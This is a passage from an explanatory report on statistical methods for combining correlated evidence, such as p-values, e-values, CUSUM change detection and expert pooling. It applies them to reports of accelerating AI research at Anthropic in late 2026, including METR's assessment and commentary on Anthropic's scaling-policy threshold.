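independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same discount for experts' forecasts. With r = 0.6, the five signals count as 5/3.4, or about 1.5, and their combined likelihood ratio is 3 to the power of 1.47, or about 5.

| Correlation r | Five signals are worth | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence from a 5% prior |
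|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 21 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 14% |

Even a small correlation between signals removes most of the evidence they would otherwise provide, and collecting more signals of the same kind recovers little of it. Signals with correlation r never provide more evidence than 1/r independent ones, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.2, for example, a hundred signals provide less evidence than five independent ones.

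In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, multiplying the experts' probabilities as if they were independent worked as well as the correct method when the correlation between experts was zero. Its accuracy fell steeply as the correlation and the number of experts rose. At a correlation of 0.5, simply averaging the probabilities worked about as well as the correct method.

Nobody has published a value of r for AI warnings in general, but one experiment measured how much language models overlap when used as judges. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes the experiment, by Kohli, in which nine models from seven model families judged the same material. Together they provided about as much information as two independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above. The figure is specific to those models and tasks, but using several AI graders to check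 a surprising result may likewise provide much less independent evidence than the number of graders implies.

The formula assumes normal errors that all share the same correlation. A single shared fault can be worse, because it can make complete agreement between signals weaker evidence than partial agreement. Suppose that each of five alarms sounds 60% of the time before a change and 20% of the time otherwise, and that there is a 5% chance of a fault, such as leaked test questions, that sets off all five whether or not a change is coming. If all five sound, their combined likelihood ratio is only about 2.5, slightly less than for one alarm on its own, because without a change the fault is much more likely than five separate false alarms. If exactly four sound, the ratio is about 40, because the fault would have set off the fifth as well.

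When a publisher withdraws one of five signals whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the formula lowers the combined likelihood ratio only from 5.0 to 4.8. But the other four signals may share the withdrawn signal's fault, since their errors are correlated. If that fault explains all five signals, credence should return to the prior.

### Tracing a common source

Forecasters can seldom discover a common source by comparing the reports themselves. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that identical sets of reports can come from copying or from independent evidence, and can therefore deserve different credences. In Bara's example, three analysts predict that a company will default. If one has read its accounts, another has its payment data and the third has interviewed its suppliers, their predictions provide three pieces of evidence. If all three started from the same credit-rating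 report, they provide only one, even if their arguments look different.

Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that wrote or extracted reports from invented documents. When the number of reports from a single document rose from 1 to 32, a method that treated them as independent became badly overconfident, and the share of its intervals that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. The problem disappeared when the same number of reports came from 16 separate documents. Grouping reports with similar wording didn't help much, because the filter that did this responded strongly to changes in how the reports presented their contents but hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of true sources.

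So the forecaster has to trace where each signal came from, and three questions cover most cases:

- Which data does it use? Two analyses of the same test results share every error in those results.
- Which method produced it? Separate tests can share a harness, a way of choosing tasks or a statistical model.
- Who supplied the information? Several news stories may all rely on one company announcement or one anonymous employee.

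For each answer, the forecaster can then suppose it is wrong and cross out every signal that would lose its support. The news accounts of METR's November 2026 update all depend on METR's study, so they count as one signal. AISI's doubling time for METR's 80% time horizons would also lose its support if METR's data were wrong, but AISI's results on its own cyber tasks would not.

A second report based on the same source can still add information, because a second reader can catch something the first misunderstood. Bara shows that repeated readings add information only up to a limit set by the source, and that this limit is lower if the readers tend to make the same errors, as copies of one AI model do.

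### Combining significance levels

Researchers often publish a p-value instead of a likelihood ratio. Here, a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there has been no change. Several methods combine a set of p-values into a single one.

Fisher's method adds their logarithms. If there is no change and the n tests are independent, −2(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, and the combined p-value is the probability of exceeding the observed sum. Stouffer's method converts each p-value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean that has that probability, and calculates

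Z = (z₁ + … + zₙ) / √n

If nothing has changed, Z has a standard normal distribution. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), Stouffer and his colleagues introduced this widely used method in 1949 in "an obscure footnote".

The Cauchy combination test, from Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, is a newer method for tests that may not be independent. It averages a different transformation of the p-values and then converts the average back:

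T = average of tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The simplest alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests and is valid under any dependence. These methods can disagree widely about the same five tests:

| Method | Five p-values of 0.10 | One of 0.001 and four of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 0.002 | 0.084 |
| Fisher | 0.011 | 0.036 |
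| Cauchy | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Bonferroni | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Stouffer's method is best at detecting a general acceleration that pushes every indicator up a little, while the Cauchy test is much better at detecting one extreme result among ordinary ones. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, explain that each standard method is the most powerful against some particular alternative. They recommend Stouffer's method for roughly normal data and Fisher's for positive quantities, such as waiting times, that would be larger if the effect were real. A forecaster should choose a method before seeing the results, since choosing the one that gives the smallest combined p-value repeats the mistake of picking the most striking indicator.

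Fisher's and Stouffer's standard formulas fail if the tests share errors. If the five z-scores behind the p-values of 0.10 have a correlation of 0.6, the correct version of Stouffer's formula divides their sum by √17 instead of √5, which raises the combined p-value from 0.002 to 0.06.

The Cauchy test handles dependence better because the average of several standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as one of them, both when they are independent and when they are all equal (*Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, 2020). So five p-values of 0.10 give exactly 0.10. Between independence and equality, the test is an approximation that works best for very small p-values. *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) points out that most earlier proofs cover only p-values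 that become nearly independent as they approach zero. It extends the guarantee to many other kinds of dependence, but only in the limit as the significance threshold approaches zero. A guarantee for every kind of dependence would require a correction that is often very conservative.

In the original Cauchy test, an indicator far below trend can also hide one far above it, because a p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 to the sum and exactly cancels one of 0.001. Gui and colleagues favour truncated versions, which limit how much a high p-value can subtract.

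None of these methods gives the probability that a change has occurred. A combined p-value of 0.005 means the results would be surprising without a change, but they might be almost as surprising with one. An artefact can also produce any p-value, and the formulas don't account for this.

If a publisher withdraws a result, the forecaster has to recalculate the combined p-value without it. In the first column of the table, losing one of the five tests raises Fisher's p-value only from 0.011 to 0.018. In the second column, losing the test with p = 0.001 raises it from 0.036 to 0.70. So it is worth calculating in advance how much a combined result depends on its strongest input.

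In medicine, people often skip this recalculation. A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies, and *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* examined 4,095 meta-analyses that included retracted trials. In the median meta-analysis, one in six trials had been retracted, and in 5% of them every trial had been. Of the 847 publications that contained these analyses, 38% came out after at least one of the retractions. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the pooled effect in 8.4% of the affected meta-analyses and changed its statistical significance in 16%. Only 5% of the reviews were corrected. Most retractions would therefore have left the conclusion unchanged, but readers couldn't know which ones without redoing the calculation.

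### E-values as betting scores

An e-value measures evidence as the result of a bet. Suppose a sceptic believes there has been no change and offers bets that are fair if that is true. Someone stakes one dollar, and the e-value is the number of dollars they have afterwards. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) formally defines it as the value of a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the sceptic is right. In that case, the chance of turning one dollar into 20 or more is at most 1 in 20.

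Likelihood ratios are e-values, so they can be read as payouts on a one-dollar bet that a change is coming. If an alarm sounds 60% of the time before a change and 20% of the time otherwise, the bet pays 3 dollars when the alarm sounds (0.6/0.2) and 50 cents when it doesn't (0.4/0.8). Without a change, the average payout is one dollar (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5).

The average of several e-values is always a valid e-value, even if they depend on each other, because averaging is like splitting the dollar among several fair bets. Multiplying them is like betting all the winnings from one signal on the next, which is valid only if each bet is still fair once the earlier results are known. Copies of the same alarm fail this condition because the first result reveals the rest. If five copies each pay 3 dollars when the alarm sounds, their product is 243, and the average payment without a change would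 be about 49 dollars instead of one.

Five e-values of 3 have an average of 3 and a product of 243. Vovk and Wang quote a rule of thumb from the statistician Harold Jeffreys in which a value below about 3.2 is barely worth mentioning and one above 100 is decisive. The same five signals can therefore be barely worth mentioning or decisive, depending only on whether they share a source. Averaging is very cautious, but when the dependence between the signals is unknown, it gives at least as much evidence of a change as any other rule that treats all the signals alike, whenever that other rule finds any.

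E-values from sequential tests can be multiplied, even if the tests aren't independent, as long as each new test is a fair bet given everything already known. For example, if a striking result from METR prompts another organisation to write new private questions and run its own test, the two e-values can be multiplied. When several groups analyse the same public dataset, Vovk and Wang recommend averaging their e-values instead.

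A forecaster who has only a p-value can convert it to an e-value. One valid formula is 0.5/√p, which turns 0.05 into 2.2, 0.01 into 5 and 0.001 into 16. A result that barely meets the usual 0.05 threshold for significance is therefore quite weak evidence by this measure.

When a publisher withdraws a signal, a forecaster who averages e-values can average the rest. A forecaster who multiplies them can usually divide the product by the withdrawn e-value, provided that the later tests remain fair without it. But if people remove faulty tests only when those tests gave low e-values, the remaining tests are no longer fair as a group, and both the average and the product will be too high.

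### Signals that arrive over time

A change may also show up as a run of slightly high readings, none of them remarkable. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule detects such runs by keeping a running total W, which starts at zero. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the rule for updating it with each new reading:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln LRₙ)

The alarm sounds when W reaches a chosen threshold h. The log likelihood ratio is negative on average before a change, so W keeps falling back to zero, and positive on average afterward, so W climbs. Without the reset to zero, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that evidence of a real change would first have to cancel.

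In the invented example below, readings are in standard deviations above trend, and a change would raise the average reading by one standard deviation. The log likelihood ratio of each reading is then the reading minus 0.5. The alarm height is 4.6.

| Model release | Reading | Log likelihood ratio | CUSUM total | Bayesian probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 4% |
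| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 11% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 27% |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 64% |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 68% |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 (alarm) | 97% |

The most striking reading, at the second release, doesn't set off the alarm, and three ordinary readings then erase its effect. Later, five moderately high readings in a row set off the alarm.

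Raising the height h makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. The mean time to a false alarm is at least exp(h) readings, and the detection delay is roughly h divided by the information per reading. This information is the average log likelihood ratio after a change, which for normally distributed readings is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. A height of 4.6 keeps false alarms to an average of one in 100 readings or fewer. A shift of one standard deviation provides 0.5 units of information per reading, so the delay is about 4.6/0.5, or nine model releases. A shift of two standard deviations reduces the delay to two or three releases.

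The exp(h) limit is cautious. For normally distributed readings, a standard approximation puts the true mean time to a false alarm at around 600 readings at this value of h. Someone willing to accept one false alarm per 100 readings could lower h to about 2.8 and wait about six releases.

The ECI record rose 15 times between January 2025 and April 2026. At that pace, a delay of nine record-setting releases lasts nearly ten months. Watching more indicators lengthens the delay if the overall number of false alarms is to stay the same. With 20 independent indicators, each can raise only about one false alarm in 2,000 readings, which requires a height of 7.6 and means a delay of about 15 releases.

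A simpler rule, the Shewhart chart, looks at each reading separately. With a false alarm rate of one in 100 readings, it sounds an alarm when a reading is more than 2.3 standard deviations above trend, so it would have done so at the second release but not during the later run. It takes about 11 releases on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, but usually detects a shift of three at the first release. People who react to single striking results are in effect using a Shewhart chart, which detects large jumps quickly but is slow to detect a modest trend break.

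A mean time to a false alarm can also be misleading. A rule that sounds at the first reading half the time and otherwise at the 199th has a mean of 100, but it would be of little use. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) studies alarms built from a sequential relative of e-values, which can include CUSUM. If the mean time to a false alarm for these alarms is set to at least b readings, the chance of a false alarm within the first t readings is also at most t/b. For b = 100, that chance is at most 10% over the first ten readings.

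Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability that a change has occurred, whereas CUSUM only raises an alarm or stays silent. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method that calculates the probability of each possible time since the last change. At every step, that time either grows by one or returns to zero, and the forecaster specifies beforehand how often to expect changes. The last column of the table uses a simplified version that assumes at most one change, of known size, with a 5% chance that it arrives before each release. The probability of a change rises to 42% after the striking second reading, then falls to 11% as ordinary readings follow.

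Suppose the tester later corrects the seventh reading from 1.9 to 0.4. Running CUSUM again from that point gives a final total of 3.2, so the alarm should never have sounded. The Bayesian estimate falls from 97% to 89%. The tester can't simply subtract the error from the final result of either method. If the tester withdrew the second reading instead, the CUSUM total at the tenth release would not change, because the total had returned to zero in between.

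Both calculations assume that the error in each reading is independent of the others. On METR's chart, successive models are tested on the same few long tasks, so errors in the human completion times for those tasks could inflate one reading after another. CUSUM would then add up the same error until it signals a change. Outliers are a separate problem, and *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) adapts the Bayesian method to allow for them.

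### Pooling experts' probabilities

Experts' forecasts can also be combined. A linear pool averages their probabilities, and a logarithmic pool averages their log odds. If three experts put the chance of a change at 5%, 10% and 60%, the linear pool gives 25% and the logarithmic pool gives 17%. The one alarmed expert raises the linear pool more.

Both kinds of average can understate the combined evidence. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Two experts each see a different toss, both get heads, and each estimates a two-thirds chance of heads. Any average of their estimates is two-thirds, but someone who had seen both tosses would say three-quarters. Moving the average closer to 0 or 1 to account for separate evidence is called extremising.

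How far a combined forecast should move from the prior depends on how much evidence the experts share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that averaging their forecasts is sensible if their evidence is nearly the same, but that separate evidence should be added together. In Kahn's example, two experts give probabilities of 70% and 80% for an event with a 50% prior. The pooled forecast should be 76% if their errors are almost perfectly correlated and 88% if their errors are independent.

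When an event is rare, extremising can move a forecast in the wrong direction, because the formulas often push it away from 50%. Suppose the prior for an abrupt change is 5% and two experts with separate evidence both say 20%. A formula that doubles the log odds gives 6%, barely above the prior. But each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and together these raise the probability from 5% to 54%. The correct formula adds the n experts' log odds and subtracts the prior log odds n − 1 times, so that the prior counts only once. Kahn remarks that people often leave out this subtraction.

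*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model, slightly extremising the average forecast is more likely to help than to harm when the experts differ in how much they know. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) adds that the average should be extremised less as experts share more information, and that it is sometimes better to move it in the opposite direction. People who forecast AI mostly read the same few charts and announcements, so an ordinary average is probably closer to the truth than a strongly extremised one.

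If an expert withdraws a forecast, the pool can simply be recalculated without it. In the example of the three experts, dropping the 60% forecast lowers both pools to about 7%. Correcting the pool is harder when a laboratory withdraws a result that all the experts relied on, because every forecast made before the withdrawal still reflects the bad evidence. The pool will be wrong until the experts have answered again, so a pooled forecast should show when each expert last updated.

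### Composite indices

Composite indices such as the ECI also combine signals. The ECI uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. In its basic form, such a model says that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through others that took both. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the ECI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

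*FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts this method to a set of computer science tasks. It also accounts for how far each attempt finished above or below a human reference solution, so a near miss counts for more than a complete failure. It calculates 90% intervals by resampling the tasks. Its index ranks AI agents almost exactly as their simple pass rates do, so a complicated index may contain no more information than a plain average when every agent takes every task. The index helps more when many scores are missing.

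An index averages out some of the noise in individual benchmarks, though it can miss a narrow improvement. Two of *Frontier Lag*'s main results kept the same direction when it replaced the ECI with either of two other scales. That supports using the index for broad comparisons, but it doesn't show that one model's jump of two or three points is real.

The index and the benchmarks inside it aren't separate signals, and neither are two estimates calculated from the same index. This will matter for the estimates of acceleration at Anthropic. If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, the publisher has to remove it and refit the index. This can change every score, including those of AI models that never took the faulty test, because that test affected the difficulty estimates for the others. A forecaster then has to recalculate any trend break from the revised scores.

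### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what form the evidence takes and whether its errors are related.

| Situation | Method | What it assumes | After a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few signals with separate sources | Multiply likelihood ratios | Unrelated errors | Divide by the withdrawn ratio |
| Similar signals with partly shared errors | Correlation discount | Normal errors, equal correlation | Recalculate, and check the other signals for the same fault |
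| Separate tests, all slightly above trend | Stouffer | Independent tests, or a known correlation | Recalculate without the p-value |
| Separate tests of positive quantities such as waiting times | Fisher | Independent tests | Recalculate without the p-value |
| Possibly dependent tests, with one or two extreme results | Truncated Cauchy | Very small p-values | Recalculate without the p-value |
| Several analyses of the same data | Average e-values | Nothing about dependence | Average the rest |
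| Tests run one after another | Multiply e-values | Each test is fair given earlier results | Divide, if later tests are still fair |
| A modest shift over many releases | CUSUM | Known trend and noise, fresh errors | Run again from the corrected reading |
| The same, when a probability is needed | Bayesian change-point detection | The same, plus a rate of changes | Run again, and the probability can fall |
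| Experts who share most of their evidence | Linear or logarithmic pool | Similar information | Ask every expert again |
| Experts with separate evidence | Add log odds, counting the prior once | Unrelated errors | Remove the expert, or ask again if others used the same evidence |
| Many benchmarks with missing scores | Composite index | One underlying ability | Fit all the scores again |

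## The acceleration reported at Anthropic in autumn 2026

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR published several estimates of how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI models than before. The best-known estimate, from METR, was about twice the earlier rate. If that is correct and the faster rate lasts, the change is a trend break. But Anthropic holds most of the evidence, so outsiders can make few of the usual checks. People who read the same documents drew very different conclusions.

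### The sequence of estimates

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

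The next estimates came in system cards, the documents AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Then, on 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its coming share sale, warning that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the date of the filing. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic had not found that any current model had passed the threshold and was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately.

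METR published two documents three days later. It estimated the speed-up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

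| Date in 2026 | Document | Speed-up or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Below 2 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Before 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 |
| 2 November | Amended prospectus | May imminently meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 overall, 1.9 on benchmarks |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | July models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

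The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are weak evidence that the acceleration is itself speeding up, because the first is a lower bound and the private estimate in August was already just below two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included newer, unreleased models. Anyone who became more alarmed with each publication was mostly reacting to the same evidence several times.

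### What the threshold requires

The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. Its models might become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress might show "dramatic acceleration". The second way has two conditions:

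- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without much help from AI.
- It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of this doubling, so that if the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

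Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms provide another threefold gain, for a ninefold total. At double the rate, the total would be 81-fold. The policy distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which need not have that effect.

The word "expect" allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met based on a forecast. This is why it could find on 2 November that none of its current models met the threshold and still warn that it might meet it imminently. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 a week later and amended the prospectus again the next day. Under the policy, Anthropic could judge that Mythos 5.2 falls short and declare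 the threshold met a day later without contradicting itself, because the declaration would be about how fast the company expects to progress, not about that one model.

The second condition requires only that AI is a plausible cause, which is easier to satisfy than METR's judgement that AI is the main one. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If METR's statistical interval were the only source of uncertainty, the chance that benchmark progress had at least doubled would be roughly 40%. So Anthropic and Cotra could disagree about the threshold while agreeing about almost everything else. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is nearly the same as progress at 2.1 times, so an announcement that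 Anthropic has passed 2.0 would be weak evidence of anything new.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous blog post summarising METR's report, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interview topics were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones.

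The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

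METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Even so, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might halt progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant one. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

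Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter.

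Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help other developers speed up too. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

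There are good reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. It was also willing to criticise its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes its view that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration. The blogger Zvi also writes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking explains the finding.

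### Staff who report working twelve times faster

According to METR's report, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same factor. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and question framing.

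METR also has experimental evidence that such reports can be wrong. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tasks with AI had taken 19% longer, so they had overstated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

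That trial used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps now. METR's follow-up work in early 2026 suggested that developers had probably become faster with AI, but the effect was hard to measure because many of them no longer wanted to do some tasks without it. The trial is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor of 1.5, the true figure would be about 8. But people who barely remember working without AI could easily misjudge the difference by more than that.

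Counts of finished work avoid this problem but have others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that a line of code is still as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI models write longer programs for the same purpose, the count exaggerates the gain. Kwa presented his conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed.

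### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra explains how a twelvefold gain in productivity and a doubling of progress could both be real. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. In Anthropic's example of a year with ninefold progress, each contributes a factor of three. If progress doubles to 81-fold (nine squared) while compute still grows only threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, or three cubed, which means improving three times as fast as before. If compute played a smaller role, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

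Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two are equally important. Progress on algorithms then grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. She also expects new ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate for today to about 10 times the labour.

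The same model can be run in the other direction. If algorithms provide half of normal progress and labour becomes L times as productive, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + √L)/2, ignoring the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

| Productivity of labour | Progress on algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
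| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

If AI had only doubled researchers' output, as in Kwa's lower bound, overall progress would be about 20% faster. To double overall progress, AI would have to raise their output far more than twofold. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra's estimate of 10 is close to the staff's 12, which she finds striking. But she reached her estimate by assuming that AI had roughly doubled progress, so it can't also be evidence that AI did. The estimate also depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine would fall to about three to five. With a weight of 0.3, it would rise to between 10 and 39.

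The subtitle of Cotra's post gives her boldest conclusion, that "if acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Acceleration would compound if faster research produced better models, which then sped up research again. But Cotra also argues that ideas get harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself is an open question, which her METR colleagues Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examined in July in a note on the economics of recursive self-improvement.

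### Old news or a misleading benchmark

Zvi also expects very fast progress, but he thought the report contained little news. He made only minor updates towards faster progress and fewer bottlenecks, because he had already made the major ones. Companies had been describing the acceleration for months, and the Opus 5.5 card had put it at 1.5 or more six weeks earlier. A reader who had fully taken in those statements should have moved little when METR raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. The report also gave such a reader a check by an outside organisation that had seen the underlying data. People who had discounted Anthropic's claims because the company had a stake in them had a good reason to update more than Zvi did.

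Zvi writes that other readers became more worried and shortened their forecast timelines. He places the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. He also passes on an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

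On another measure, the same scenario looks far too fast. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the scenario with data on real work inside AI companies and finds that it overestimates the length of task AI can complete more than 100-fold. He starts from the 80% time horizons mentioned earlier, which are about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer.

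Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing the benchmark figures by ten still leaves them three to four times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon on its own research tasks rose much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

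A constant gap would only delay the forecasts, by about 20 months if the gap is a factor of 33 (about five doublings) and each doubling takes four months. A growing gap would be more serious, because benchmark progress would be a poor guide to progress on real research. Naam's comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which publishes less than OpenAI does, so he can't show whether the same gap exists there. His evidence is a strong reason to doubt that benchmark gains will carry over to real work, but it hardly affects the claim that Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster.

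Naam also questions what caused the acceleration. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their analysis does not settle how much came from AI. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so compute for experiments, extra staff and better data remain possible causes.

### Counting the sources

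Many of the reports of this acceleration share the same sources. Anthropic described it in a risk report, two system cards and a prospectus. METR confirmed it, but METR's headline measurement is based on an index that Anthropic built. Newspapers on several continents covered the acceleration, all relying on METR's report, and KSL and ETV Bharat carried largely the same article. Cotra, Zvi and others drew forecasts from the acceleration, and Cotra's post also relies on METR's report.

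The two system cards, METR's benchmark estimate and Cotra's post together deserve little more weight than a single signal, because a fault in AECI would undermine nearly all of them. If each had a likelihood ratio of 4, treating them as independent would wrongly give a combined ratio of 256. METR's other evidence adds something, because its staff saw data on training and algorithmic efficiency that don't depend on benchmarks, but outsiders know only that METR found this evidence persuasive.

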